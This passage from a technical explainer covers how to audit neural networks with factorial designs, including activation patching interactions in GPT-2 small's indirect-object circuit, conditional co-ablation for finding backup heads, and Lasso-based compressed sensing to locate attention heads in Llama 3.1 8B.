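| Chosen by the audit, with penalty | 75.1% | 0.998 |
| Chosen by the audit, no penalty | 79.0% | 0.9995 |
| Random | 82.4% | 1.000 |
| Domain randomization | 85.1% | 1.000 |

Sarkar calls the last two rows oracle references because they draw on the full balanced range of images. But anyone who can render the targeted images can also render random ones, so the comparison is fair for a team with a good renderer. In these experiments, the audit is useful for explaining the failures, but there is no evidence that it chooses better training data.

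After the correction, the segmentation model's F fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity, but rose from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity and from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that suppressing one cue frees capacity that the network then uses to pick up others.

At least part of the rise may come from how F is calculated. F is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, and the variation within groups probably shrank a great deal as the model approached perfect performance. A small effect of camera angle that had been lost among other errors would then have a large F even if the effect had not grown. Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after the repair would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an auditor should repeat the whole audit after a repair, including the factors that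 passed the first time.

### When the generator changes more than one factor

Both methods assume that the picture has the levels the auditor asked for. Sarkar's third experiment breaks this assumption with a generator in which style also affects object size. Objects in a "rough" style come out 30 percent larger and those in a "sketchy" style 21 percent smaller, so a large sketchy object is about as big as a medium clean one. Replacing a perfect generator with this one raised F from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and lowered it from 11.4 to 3.6 for size.

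Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect such entanglement, but this requires a perfect generator for comparison, which is seldom available outside an experiment. An auditor who saw only the F of 7.1 could not tell whether the model was sensitive to style or the generator was changing the size. The F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although nothing had leaked into shape. Measuring the objects in the pictures would be a more direct test.

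Generators trained on photographs have this problem even when no one introduces it deliberately. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a standard way of strengthening the instruction to make a face smile also changed the person's age and identity and added glasses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes single edits that altered hair colour, gender and makeup together, and reduces the problem by moving along one learned direction at a time.

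Sometimes the generator does not make the requested edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested adding beards to women's faces, a rare combination in the training data, and found that the generator kept the original features instead. This is especially bad because the audit loses the unusual combinations it was meant to test. Suppose a generator asked for a red mug in the street produces a white one. In the four-run mug audit from the first section, the last score would be 0.86 instead of 0.40, the estimated effect of colour would shrink from −0.24 to −0.01, and the interaction would almost vanish.

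The auditor therefore has to check the pictures as well as the instructions. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) filtered edited faces automatically, then asked people whether the intended attribute had changed and whether others, such as hair colour, had stayed the same. An auditor can do this for a sample of every configuration, giving the most attention to rare combinations. Discarding the failures is not enough if it leaves some configurations empty. A 3D renderer avoids most of these problems, but its pictures are less realistic.

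### Average or worst case

The two audits can also disagree when the images are perfect. Suppose two models score images for "mug", where A is the mug and B to F are five nuisance factors. The first model has a steady fault, and its score is 2A + B. The second has a rare fault, and its score is 2A, minus 4 when all five nuisance factors are at +1.

| | Steady fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coefficient apart from A | 1 | 0.125 |
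| Variance due to nuisance factors | 1 | 0.48 |
| Largest shift from the mean, mug fixed | 1 | 3.9 |
| IRS for the mug | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Mug pictures that score below zero | none | 1 in 32 |

If the tolerance is a tenth of A's coefficient, an audit of average effects fails the first model and passes the second, but the IRS ranks the first model higher. If a score above zero means "mug", only the second model ever gives a wrong answer. But if another program uses the score as a measurement, the first model's constant error may do more harm, particularly if the rare combination never occurs in use.

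The choice should therefore depend on whether harm accumulates over many ordinary cases or comes from a single bad one. This choice also affects how many runs the audit needs, because a maximum depends on one configuration, which a fraction may leave out. For the mug model with the triple fault, the IRS is 0.29 over all 64 configurations. The eight-run fraction with D = AB gives 0.38, and the version with D = −AB, which omits the triple fault, gives 0.57. A worst-case score from a fraction covers only the configurations in that fraction, and finding rare triggers requires designs made for that purpose.

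Noise causes the opposite error. Suter and colleagues point out that the IRS compares means, so a single odd image should not matter much, but this requires many images per configuration. With independent, normally distributed noise, the largest deviation for a faultless model would average about 2.3 standard deviations over 32 configurations and 3.4 over 1,024, so the model would seem to get worse as the audit covered more configurations.

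Suter and colleagues recommend using both average and worst-case measures. An auditor can compute both from the same runs and report the average effects, the worst configuration found, and the number of configurations tried. The auditor first needs to remeasure the worst configuration on new images, because the largest of many noisy values is usually an overestimate.

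## Detecting interactions between model components

Components inside a network are harder to change independently than objects in a rendered image, because each component's input depends on the output of earlier ones. An attention head can look useless because a second head does the same work, or look essential only because a later head relies on its output. An auditor has to change components in combination to tell these cases apart.

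### The circuit behind most of the evidence

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentences about Mary and John with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The explanation covers 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
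| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads (three groups) | 9 | Detect that "John" appears twice and pass on where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the output towards the wrong name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute to the answer after the name movers are gone |

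The backups are an example of self-repair, in which removing one component changes others so that part of the lost effect returns. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which self-repair restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

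### Patching as a two-by-two experiment

A patch involves two factors, the component's own output and everything else in the running total that later layers read. Each can come from a clean prompt or a corrupted one, such as one with three different names, so there are four possible runs. The later layers recompute in all four.

| Component's output | Everything else | Run | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
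| corrupted | corrupted | ordinary corrupted run | y00 |
| clean | corrupted | denoising | y10 |
| corrupted | clean | noising | y01 |
| clean | clean | ordinary clean run | y11 |

Denoising restores the component in a corrupted run, and noising corrupts it in a clean run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measure different things. They borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable:

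- Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = y10 − y00.
- Noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE = y11 − y01.
- The interaction is INT = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so NIE = PIE + INT. (Some authors call PIE the "natural indirect effect".) In factorial design terms, noising and denoising each change one factor at a time, from opposite baselines. The component's main effect is the average of NIE and PIE, and the interaction coefficient is a quarter of INT.

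The difference can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three different names. The table gives some of their averages in logits and each head's rank among the 144. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
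| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has the strongest denoising effect in the model, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it in the noising run. The effect of L9H6 changes sign, so an auditor using noising alone would list a name mover among the most harmful heads. An auditor using denoising alone would underestimate L8H6 and L5H5, which have almost no effect in that run. PIE also varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation exceeds the size of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

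### Why the interaction grows with distance

The four runs differ in z, the total of what the component and everything else write. If the later layers computed the output as an affine function of z, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, the component's change would add the same amount to the output whatever the rest of the total was. NIE would then equal PIE, and INT would be zero.

The result is different when the output is a curved function of the total, z. Suppose the output is z², the corrupted total is 0, the component's clean value adds 1, and the clean value of everything else adds 2. The possible totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs are 0, 1, 4 and 9. Denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, noising gives 9 − 4 = 5, and the interaction is the difference, 4. Halving the component's change would reduce the interaction to 2, and halving both changes would reduce it to 1.

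Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for any smooth downstream computation:

INT = (change in the component) × (average curvature) × (change in everything else)

The two changes are vectors, and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction's size is therefore at most the product of the two distances and the largest curvature in that region. When the researchers gradually moved six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

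Noising and denoising should therefore disagree more when the prompts differ more. The table shows how closely the two methods' rankings of the heads matched. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
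| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings disagree about L9H9 and L9H6, which are among the most important heads. A low correlation may also partly reflect differences in the order of heads that matter little to the task, and an auditor can ignore those differences.

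An auditor could keep the interaction small by choosing similar prompts, but this hides some components. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both. Noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, even though it ranks one of them, L5H5, second when the corrupted prompt has three different names. Swapped names work well for tracing which name the model picks, but finding the heads that detect repetition requires a corrupted prompt without a repeated name, and the auditor should then expect interactions.

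Researchers use small transformers compiled from programs to evaluate circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these models and found that in 99 of them, every interaction between components was essentially zero. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Reading the sign

The AND and OR gates from the section on failures have interactions of opposite sign. Suppose the output is 1 when a two-component circuit works and 0 when it fails.

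| | AND: both needed | OR: either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of noising one component (NIE) | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of denoising one component (PIE) | 0 | 1 |
| INT | +1 | −1 |
| Loss from removing both, minus the two separate losses | −1 | +1 |

The last row reverses the signs because it measures losses. In an AND gate, the loss from removing both components is smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, and in an OR gate it is larger. The *extra loss* is the joint loss minus this sum.

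L8H6 and L5H5 fit the AND pattern and L9H9 fits the OR pattern, but INT treats the rest of the model as one block, so it doesn't identify the other component in the gate. It also doesn't establish that there is a gate. The negative name movers have a positive INT, like the induction heads, but the two groups interact in opposite ways with the S-inhibition heads. The extra loss is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head, as expected when one head depends on another. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. A negative name mover does less harm once an S-inhibition head is removed, which fits neither an AND nor an OR gate.

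### Removing several components at once

Auditors usually want to know what happens when a whole group of components fails. For two components, the loss is the two separate losses plus one extra loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that for a larger set C

loss(C) = sum of the separate losses + one extra term for every subset of two or more components

Each separate loss is a noising effect, so it also splits into PIE + INT. This is the same kind of expansion as in the first section, but measured from the intact model instead of from the average over all configurations. For the 26 IOI heads, it has about 67 million extra terms. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute, comparing the loss from removing a group with the sum of the separate losses. A difference proves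 that some components interact, but equality is weaker evidence that they don't, because interactions may cancel.

Interactions can be large enough to reverse the sign of a group of heads' effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are replaced. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which would show only the positive effect of these heads.

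Measuring pairs of components can also correct a published account of a circuit. Earlier researchers described the first few MLP layers in the greater-than task as a chain in which most layers rely on those before them. Ablating layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. Replacing each output with its value on a corrupted prompt, instead of an average, gave an excess of about the same size.

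For two specific components, the auditor also has to decide whether the later one may respond to the earlier one. If head A feeds head B, patching A alone lets B recompute, so B takes neither its clean value nor one the auditor chose. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much remains undetermined in this case. If the output is a cubic polynomial in two activations and B depends linearly on A, patching one activation at a time determines only 7 of the polynomial's 10 coefficients, however many patches the auditor makes. With five activations, it determines 16 of 56.

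Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing combinations for S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small, forcing the outputs of both heads. In a typical case, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62 percent of its usual size, although the change was typically 17.4 percent for the worst combination. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to rounding error.

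This result is compatible with the large INT of the S-inhibition heads, because these heads work by changing what the name movers write, which Kadu and colleagues deliberately held fixed. The same pair of heads can therefore interact strongly or hardly at all, depending on whether the later head is allowed to recompute its output. An audit report should specify whether it was.

### Conditional co-ablation

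Testing every pair of 144 heads takes 10,296 joint runs and may still miss a backup head whose effect appears only after several others are removed. An auditor who already knows which heads normally perform the task can use a much smaller design. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls these heads the primary set and treats them as a single factor that is either intact or removed. It then measures each candidate head's effect in both states.

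For a candidate u, the method takes these steps:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record the change in the logits.
2. Remove the whole primary set S, then remove u as well, and record the further change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

A high score means that u matters more once the primary set is removed. Size here is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, so the score covers the whole output, not just the two names.

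Step 2 captures every interaction between u and the primary set. Suppose S contains two heads, s and t, and write each loss as a sum of separate and extra terms:

- loss(s, t, u) = s + t + u + st + su + tu + stu
- loss(s, t) = s + t + st

The difference is u + su + tu + stu. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model leaves su + tu + stu, which is every term that links u to the primary set. With three primary heads there are seven such terms, but the design still needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. The 141 candidates in GPT-2 small therefore require 284 runs, each covering the whole set of prompts. Measuring every candidate with every primary head separately would take 568 runs and miss the terms with three or more heads.

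Those larger terms can matter, for example, when the output stays intact as long as any one of s, t and u is present, because su and tu are then both zero and the whole backup effect is in stu. But they added little on the IOI circuit, where a version of the method limited to pairs identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full version.

Subtracting sizes understates the change when an effect reverses direction. If logit difference is the only measure, a head whose effect goes from −0.3 to +0.3 when the primary set is removed scores zero, even though its effect changed by 0.6. An auditor who cares about one output should also compare the signed effects, which requires no extra runs.

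### How well it finds the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the method with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight published backups as the correct answers.

| Ranking method | Uses the primary set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head from the intact model | no | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | no | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the primary set, without the subtraction | yes | 0.758 |
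| Correlation with the primary heads' activity | yes | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | yes | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the right name | yes | 0.971 |

The rise from 0.665 to 0.941 overstates the benefit of conditional co-ablation, because only that method was given the primary set. The comparison with 0.758 is fairer and shows that the subtraction matters. Even with an AUROC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight heads, and about six in the top twenty.

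Denoising would also have been a stronger baseline than any of the methods tested on the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' published ranks for the same eight backups imply an AUROC of about 0.86 for denoising and 0.67 for noising. Denoising needs one run per head and no primary set. It cannot show what a head backs up, but it is a good first step in a search for OR gates.

The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect on the answer after removing the name movers, which favors a method that measures growth after the same removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built a second set of five likely backups, chosen by their attention patterns and small direct contributions in the intact model. The method identified these with an AUROC of 0.983, against 0.444 for removing single heads. Scoring heads by their correlation with the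 primary heads' activity reached 0.955, which means that much of the information was available without removing any heads.

The evidence that the eight backups really interact with the name movers is stronger. The table gives the fall in the logit difference.

| Removed heads | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

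The effects within each group look nearly additive. Removing both groups together causes a loss of 1.30, while the separate losses are 0.28 and 0.30, so the interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Another test removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response makes up for part of the loss.

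To check whether any large disturbance would have exposed the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUROC on new prompts averaged 0.40, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

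Conditional co-ablation is well supported for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but there is little evidence so far that it beats methods that need less compute elsewhere. No other model has a published list of backups, so the researchers used four induction heads as the primary set in eight models from outside the GPT-2 family. They removed ten further heads chosen by each method and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads. Conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as the random choice across the eight models. But its average ratio over model families was 6.70, slightly below the 6.86 of the gradient-based method that reached only 0.665 on the IOI backups. In a separate test on four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

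### Why three backups seem not to respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how the eight backup heads respond to ablating the name movers, and found that three barely change. The table shows how much each head's effect on the logit difference grows.

| Backup | Growth after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|
| L11H2 | 0.596 |
| L10H2 | 0.260 |
| L10H6 | 0.097 |
| L11H9 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.028 |
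| L10H1 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | 0.009 |
| L10H10 | −0.015 |

L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10 have the three smallest values, which is surprising because they are among the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. L11H2, which changes the most, works against the right answer in the intact model and helps only after the name movers are removed.

The two papers disagree less when both use the same response. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing one backup lowered the logit difference by 0.046 on average, and by 0.102 when the name movers were also removed, a growth of 0.056. The average in the table above is larger, at 0.13. Both papers therefore find modest growth for a typical single head. The growth for the whole group, 0.72, is larger than the 0.45 obtained by multiplying 0.056 by eight, which suggests that the backups also partly cover for one another.

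The high AUROC is based on a response measured across every token in the vocabulary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that less than 1 percent of each backup head's effect, measured as squared size, lies in the difference between the two names. A head could therefore score highly because it changes the logits of many other tokens after the name movers are removed, even if its effect on the choice between Mary and John stays the same. This is probably the main reason the papers seem to conflict.

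The ablation method is a weaker explanation, at least for the backups as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets outputs to zero by default, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues insert outputs from prompts with three different names. When zeros were replaced with averages, random values or outputs from other prompts, the AUROC in *Conditional Co-Ablation* stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Changing the sentence template also had little effect, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on two alternatives. But the outputs from other prompts came from ordinary IOI prompts at random positions, rather than from matching prompts without a repeated name. An AUROC over eight heads could also stay high even if three of them stopped responding.

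The choice of ablation method can change the size of the measured effect. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that restoring a circuit by patching and setting it to zero gave effects that differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in five cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute such differences to how much of a component's signal each method removes. They moved components in steps between their values on a true statement and on its false counterpart, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly. The same was true of seven of the ten IOI heads they could test, all of them counterweights, whose contribution to the answer rises as the name movers' signal fades.

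If the responses are linear, changing the ablation method should scale them all by about the same factor. This could make every backup head respond weakly, but it would not leave L10H10 unchanged while L10H2 responds strongly. The argument is not conclusive, because three of the ten heads did not follow the pattern, and an output from a prompt with three different names may not lie on the line between the two values that Ahmad and colleagues used.

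A head that works against the correct answer can also compensate for the removal of other heads. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are removed, a larger change (1.52) than in any of the eight backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the response of the backup heads grew and the heads that suppress copying lost nearly all their strength. The difference matters for an audit because ablating a backup head in the intact model has little effect, while ablating a head that works against the correct answer improves the model's answer.

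An auditor could resolve the disagreement by measuring each backup's growth on one set of prompts with both responses and both ablation methods. Every run yields both responses, so eight candidates take only 36 runs: a clean run, a corrupted run to supply the replacement outputs, and, for each ablation method, one run with only the name movers removed and two runs per candidate. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that the backups as a group compensate for the name movers, while the role of L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10 is uncertain.

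### What the auditor must know in advance

Conditional co-ablation works only if the auditor can specify a primary set of heads, though the set need not be complete. With just one of the three name movers, the AUROC was still 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out relevant ones, and adding four lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.74. Using the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers gave 0.69. An auditor who is unsure which heads to include should therefore start with a small set of heads that are almost certainly involved.

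Denoising is a reasonable way to choose them when no one has published a circuit. On the IOI task, the three heads with the largest denoising effects are the three name movers, while noising ranks them 10th, 12th and 142nd. This evidence comes from one circuit that was already known, and denoising would have missed the primary set in an AND gate, so the auditor should scan with both denoising and noising. Scanning all 144 heads both ways takes 290 runs, including the clean and corrupted ones, and gives PIE, NIE and INT for every head.

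Even with a correct primary set S, the design misses backups that can cover for each other, because it measures each candidate's interaction with S but not interactions between candidates. Suppose the output is preserved if any one of S, u and v is working. Removing S and u leaves v, and removing S and v leaves u, so both candidates score zero. The auditor can partly guard against this by removing S together with whole groups of candidates, such as all the heads in one layer, and then splitting any group whose joint loss exceeds the sum of its members' losses. If there is no plausible primary set, the auditor has to search among all the interactions, which requires assuming that only a few are large.

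## Finding a few effects among hundreds of factors

Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads. With each head as a factor, the smallest regular fractional design takes 2,048 runs and still aliases main effects with interactions. But if only a handful of heads matter for a task, an auditor can find them with far fewer runs than heads. This assumption, called sparsity, also lets the auditor search for interactions without listing them all.

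### Six heads in four runs

Suppose an auditor ablates each of six heads in a different pair of runs.

| Run | Heads ablated | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 10 |
| 3 | B, D, F | 0 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 10 |

If the effects add up, these results give four equations for six unknown effects, and many solutions fit them. In one, ablating any one of A, C, D and F lowers the score by 5 points, and ablating B raises it by 10. In another, E alone accounts for the full 10-point drop.

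An auditor who believes that few heads matter will choose E. The Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, makes the same choice. It minimises

½ · (mean squared error) + λ · (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute values sum to 10 for E alone and to 30 for the rival solution. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the rest, so the auditor should remeasure any effect the Lasso selects.

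These four runs can identify one important head but not two. If B and E each cost 10 points, accuracy falls by 10 in every run, and A with F or C with D would explain that equally well. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rule of thumb for finding k important factors among N:

runs needed ∝ k · log(N/k)

For five heads among 1,024, the right-hand side is 27 (with natural logarithms), and doubling the total to 2,048 adds less than 4. The rule leaves out a constant, so it is a better guide to how the number of measurements needed grows than to the number itself.

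Statisticians call a plan with more factors than runs a supersaturated design. The columns of such a design cannot all be uncorrelated, so in 1962 Booth and Cox proposed choosing balanced columns that are as close to uncorrelated as possible. In *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2023) instead asked which columns give the Lasso the best chance of finding the important factors and the signs of their effects. They prove that uncorrelated columns are ideal when the signs are unknown, but that small, equal, positive correlations are better when the signs are known. An auditor of attention heads often has a good guess at the signs, since removing an important head usually lowers accuracy. Stallrich and colleagues also note that purely random designs generally do badly with few runs. Their theory covers only main effects.

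### Searching 1,024 heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to six models with 512 to 1,920 attention heads. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of heads for each run, balanced so that every head appears in about the same number of runs.
2. In each run, set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on the task, typically with 100 questions.
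3. Fit a Lasso with one coefficient per head.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

Ablating the five heads the method selected for maths lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points across the six models, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the selected heads' outputs with zeros lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41 points, replacing them with averages lowered it by 36, and ablating five random heads lowered it by only 6. Ablating the selected heads also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, so their effect is not specific to GSM8K. However, they are not a complete circuit, since a model that kept them but lost most of the others did poorly.

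The next table compares search methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Greedy search ablates every head in turn, keeps the most damaging one ablated, and repeats the scan until it has selected five heads. Each entry is the drop in score after ablating the five selected heads, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Search | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
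| One head at a time, one scan | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Lasso, unbalanced random subsets | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 85.4 (400) | 28.3 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced random subsets | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

Bair and colleagues describe the saving as up to 50-fold, which is right for maths compared with greedy search. Compared with a single scan, the saving is about tenfold for maths and fivefold for code and swearing. Balancing the subsets helped on three of the four tasks and halved the number of runs on the fourth. The maths figure for balanced subsets is better than the average over three random seeds, which was 40.6.

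The published run counts seem to leave out the runs used for tuning. Bair and colleagues tried several numbers of runs and several shares of heads to ablate, and kept the setting whose selected heads did the most damage. Their recommended starting grid has 100, 200 or 300 runs and shares of 1, 2 or 5 percent. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, more than the 1,024 of a single scan. The method therefore saves runs only for an auditor who can reuse settings from a similar model, or who fits several analyses to the same runs.

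### Too few runs to tell two heads apart

The setting chosen for maths in Llama 3.1 8B ablates 2 percent of the heads in each of 100 runs, so each head is off in only two runs. There are 4,950 possible pairs of runs, so if the subsets are otherwise random, nearly one head in five will be off in the same two runs as another head. Such heads have identical columns, and no regression can separate them. At the bottom of the recommended grid, with 100 runs and 1 percent ablated, each head is off only once and shares its column with about nine others. That plan can find a group of about ten heads that contains an important one, but it cannot identify which head in the group is important.

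This may partly explain why the selected heads vary. Bair and colleagues compared their selections with the ranking from a single scan. With 100 runs, the Lasso's top two contained on average half of the scan's top two, and its top five contained a third of the scan's top five. With 300 runs, these shares rose to two thirds and just over half. The researchers point out that two heads account for 35 points of the damage on maths, so disagreement about the others matters little. Earlier work on arithmetic also supports those two heads, finding that one tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. But an audit with 100 runs would miss one of the two about half the time. Repeating the search with newly drawn subsets breaks most of the ties, because two heads that share a column once will rarely do so again.

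### How many heads to ablate in each run

The share of heads ablated per run matters as much as the number of runs. A regression estimates a head's effect most precisely when that head is ablated in half the runs, and a theorem covered in the next section also supports using one half. But a language model with half its heads ablated may produce nothing useful, in which case every run scores zero.

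A few heads make this problem worse. Bair and colleagues found three "universal" heads in the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B that affect many tasks at once. Ablating one of them reduced average maths accuracy almost to zero, and the model often repeated one sentence over and over. The table shows how likely a run is to leave all three heads intact. The last column gives the number of runs needed to reach a given precision, relative to a design that ablates half the heads, if the noise is the same.

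| Share ablated | Heads off per run | Runs that spare all three universal heads | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 97% | 25 |
| 2% | 20 | 94% | 13 |
| 5% | 51 | 86% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 102 | 73% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 512 | 12.5% | 1 |

Bair and colleagues tried ablating up to 10 percent of the heads in each run and settled on 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model and task. An auditor who already knows which heads are universal can leave them on in every run and ablate a larger share of the others.

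Ablating a low share of heads in each run also makes it harder to detect heads that back each other up. Suppose accuracy falls by D only when heads A and B are both off, and that each run ablates a share q of the heads. The average difference in accuracy between runs with A on and runs with A off is then qD. When q is one half, this is D/2, as in the balanced designs described earlier. When q is 2 percent, it is D/50. In 100 runs, A and B would be off together 0.04 times on average, so the failure would never appear in 24 out of 25 audits. Ablating twenty heads at once is therefore hardly better than ablating one at a time for testing any particular pair.

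An AND gate, where the task needs both heads, is easier to find, but its coefficients overstate the combined effect. Each head gets a coefficient of (1 − q)D, so when q is 2 percent the two add up to 1.96D, although ablating both has an effect of only D.

### Does the response add up, and is it sparse?

The Lasso in this method treats every interaction as noise. Bair and colleagues defend this as an approximation for the few heads that matter, citing the damage those heads do. But a list of damaging heads would look much the same whether or not other heads interact.

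Their comparison with greedy search is more informative. If effects added up exactly and there were no noise, greedy search and a single scan would choose the same five heads, because ablating one head would not change the effects of the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists shared three heads for maths, two for rhyming and one each for code and swearing. Ablating the heads chosen by greedy search also did more damage on all four tasks. Noise must explain part of the difference, especially for swearing, where the search used only six prompts. Still, the results suggest that interactions between heads affect which ones look important after the first one or two.

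Because the selection rule keeps only the heads with the most negative coefficients, it misses heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The Lasso estimates coefficients for these heads too, so an auditor should also check the most positive coefficients.

The sparsity assumption can also fail. Bair and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for attention heads responsible for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of their search methods found heads whose removal lowered accuracy much, and ablating the top five lowered it by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The model clearly has this knowledge, since it answers 46 to 73 percent of the four-option questions correctly. An auditor who finds no important heads therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks a capability.

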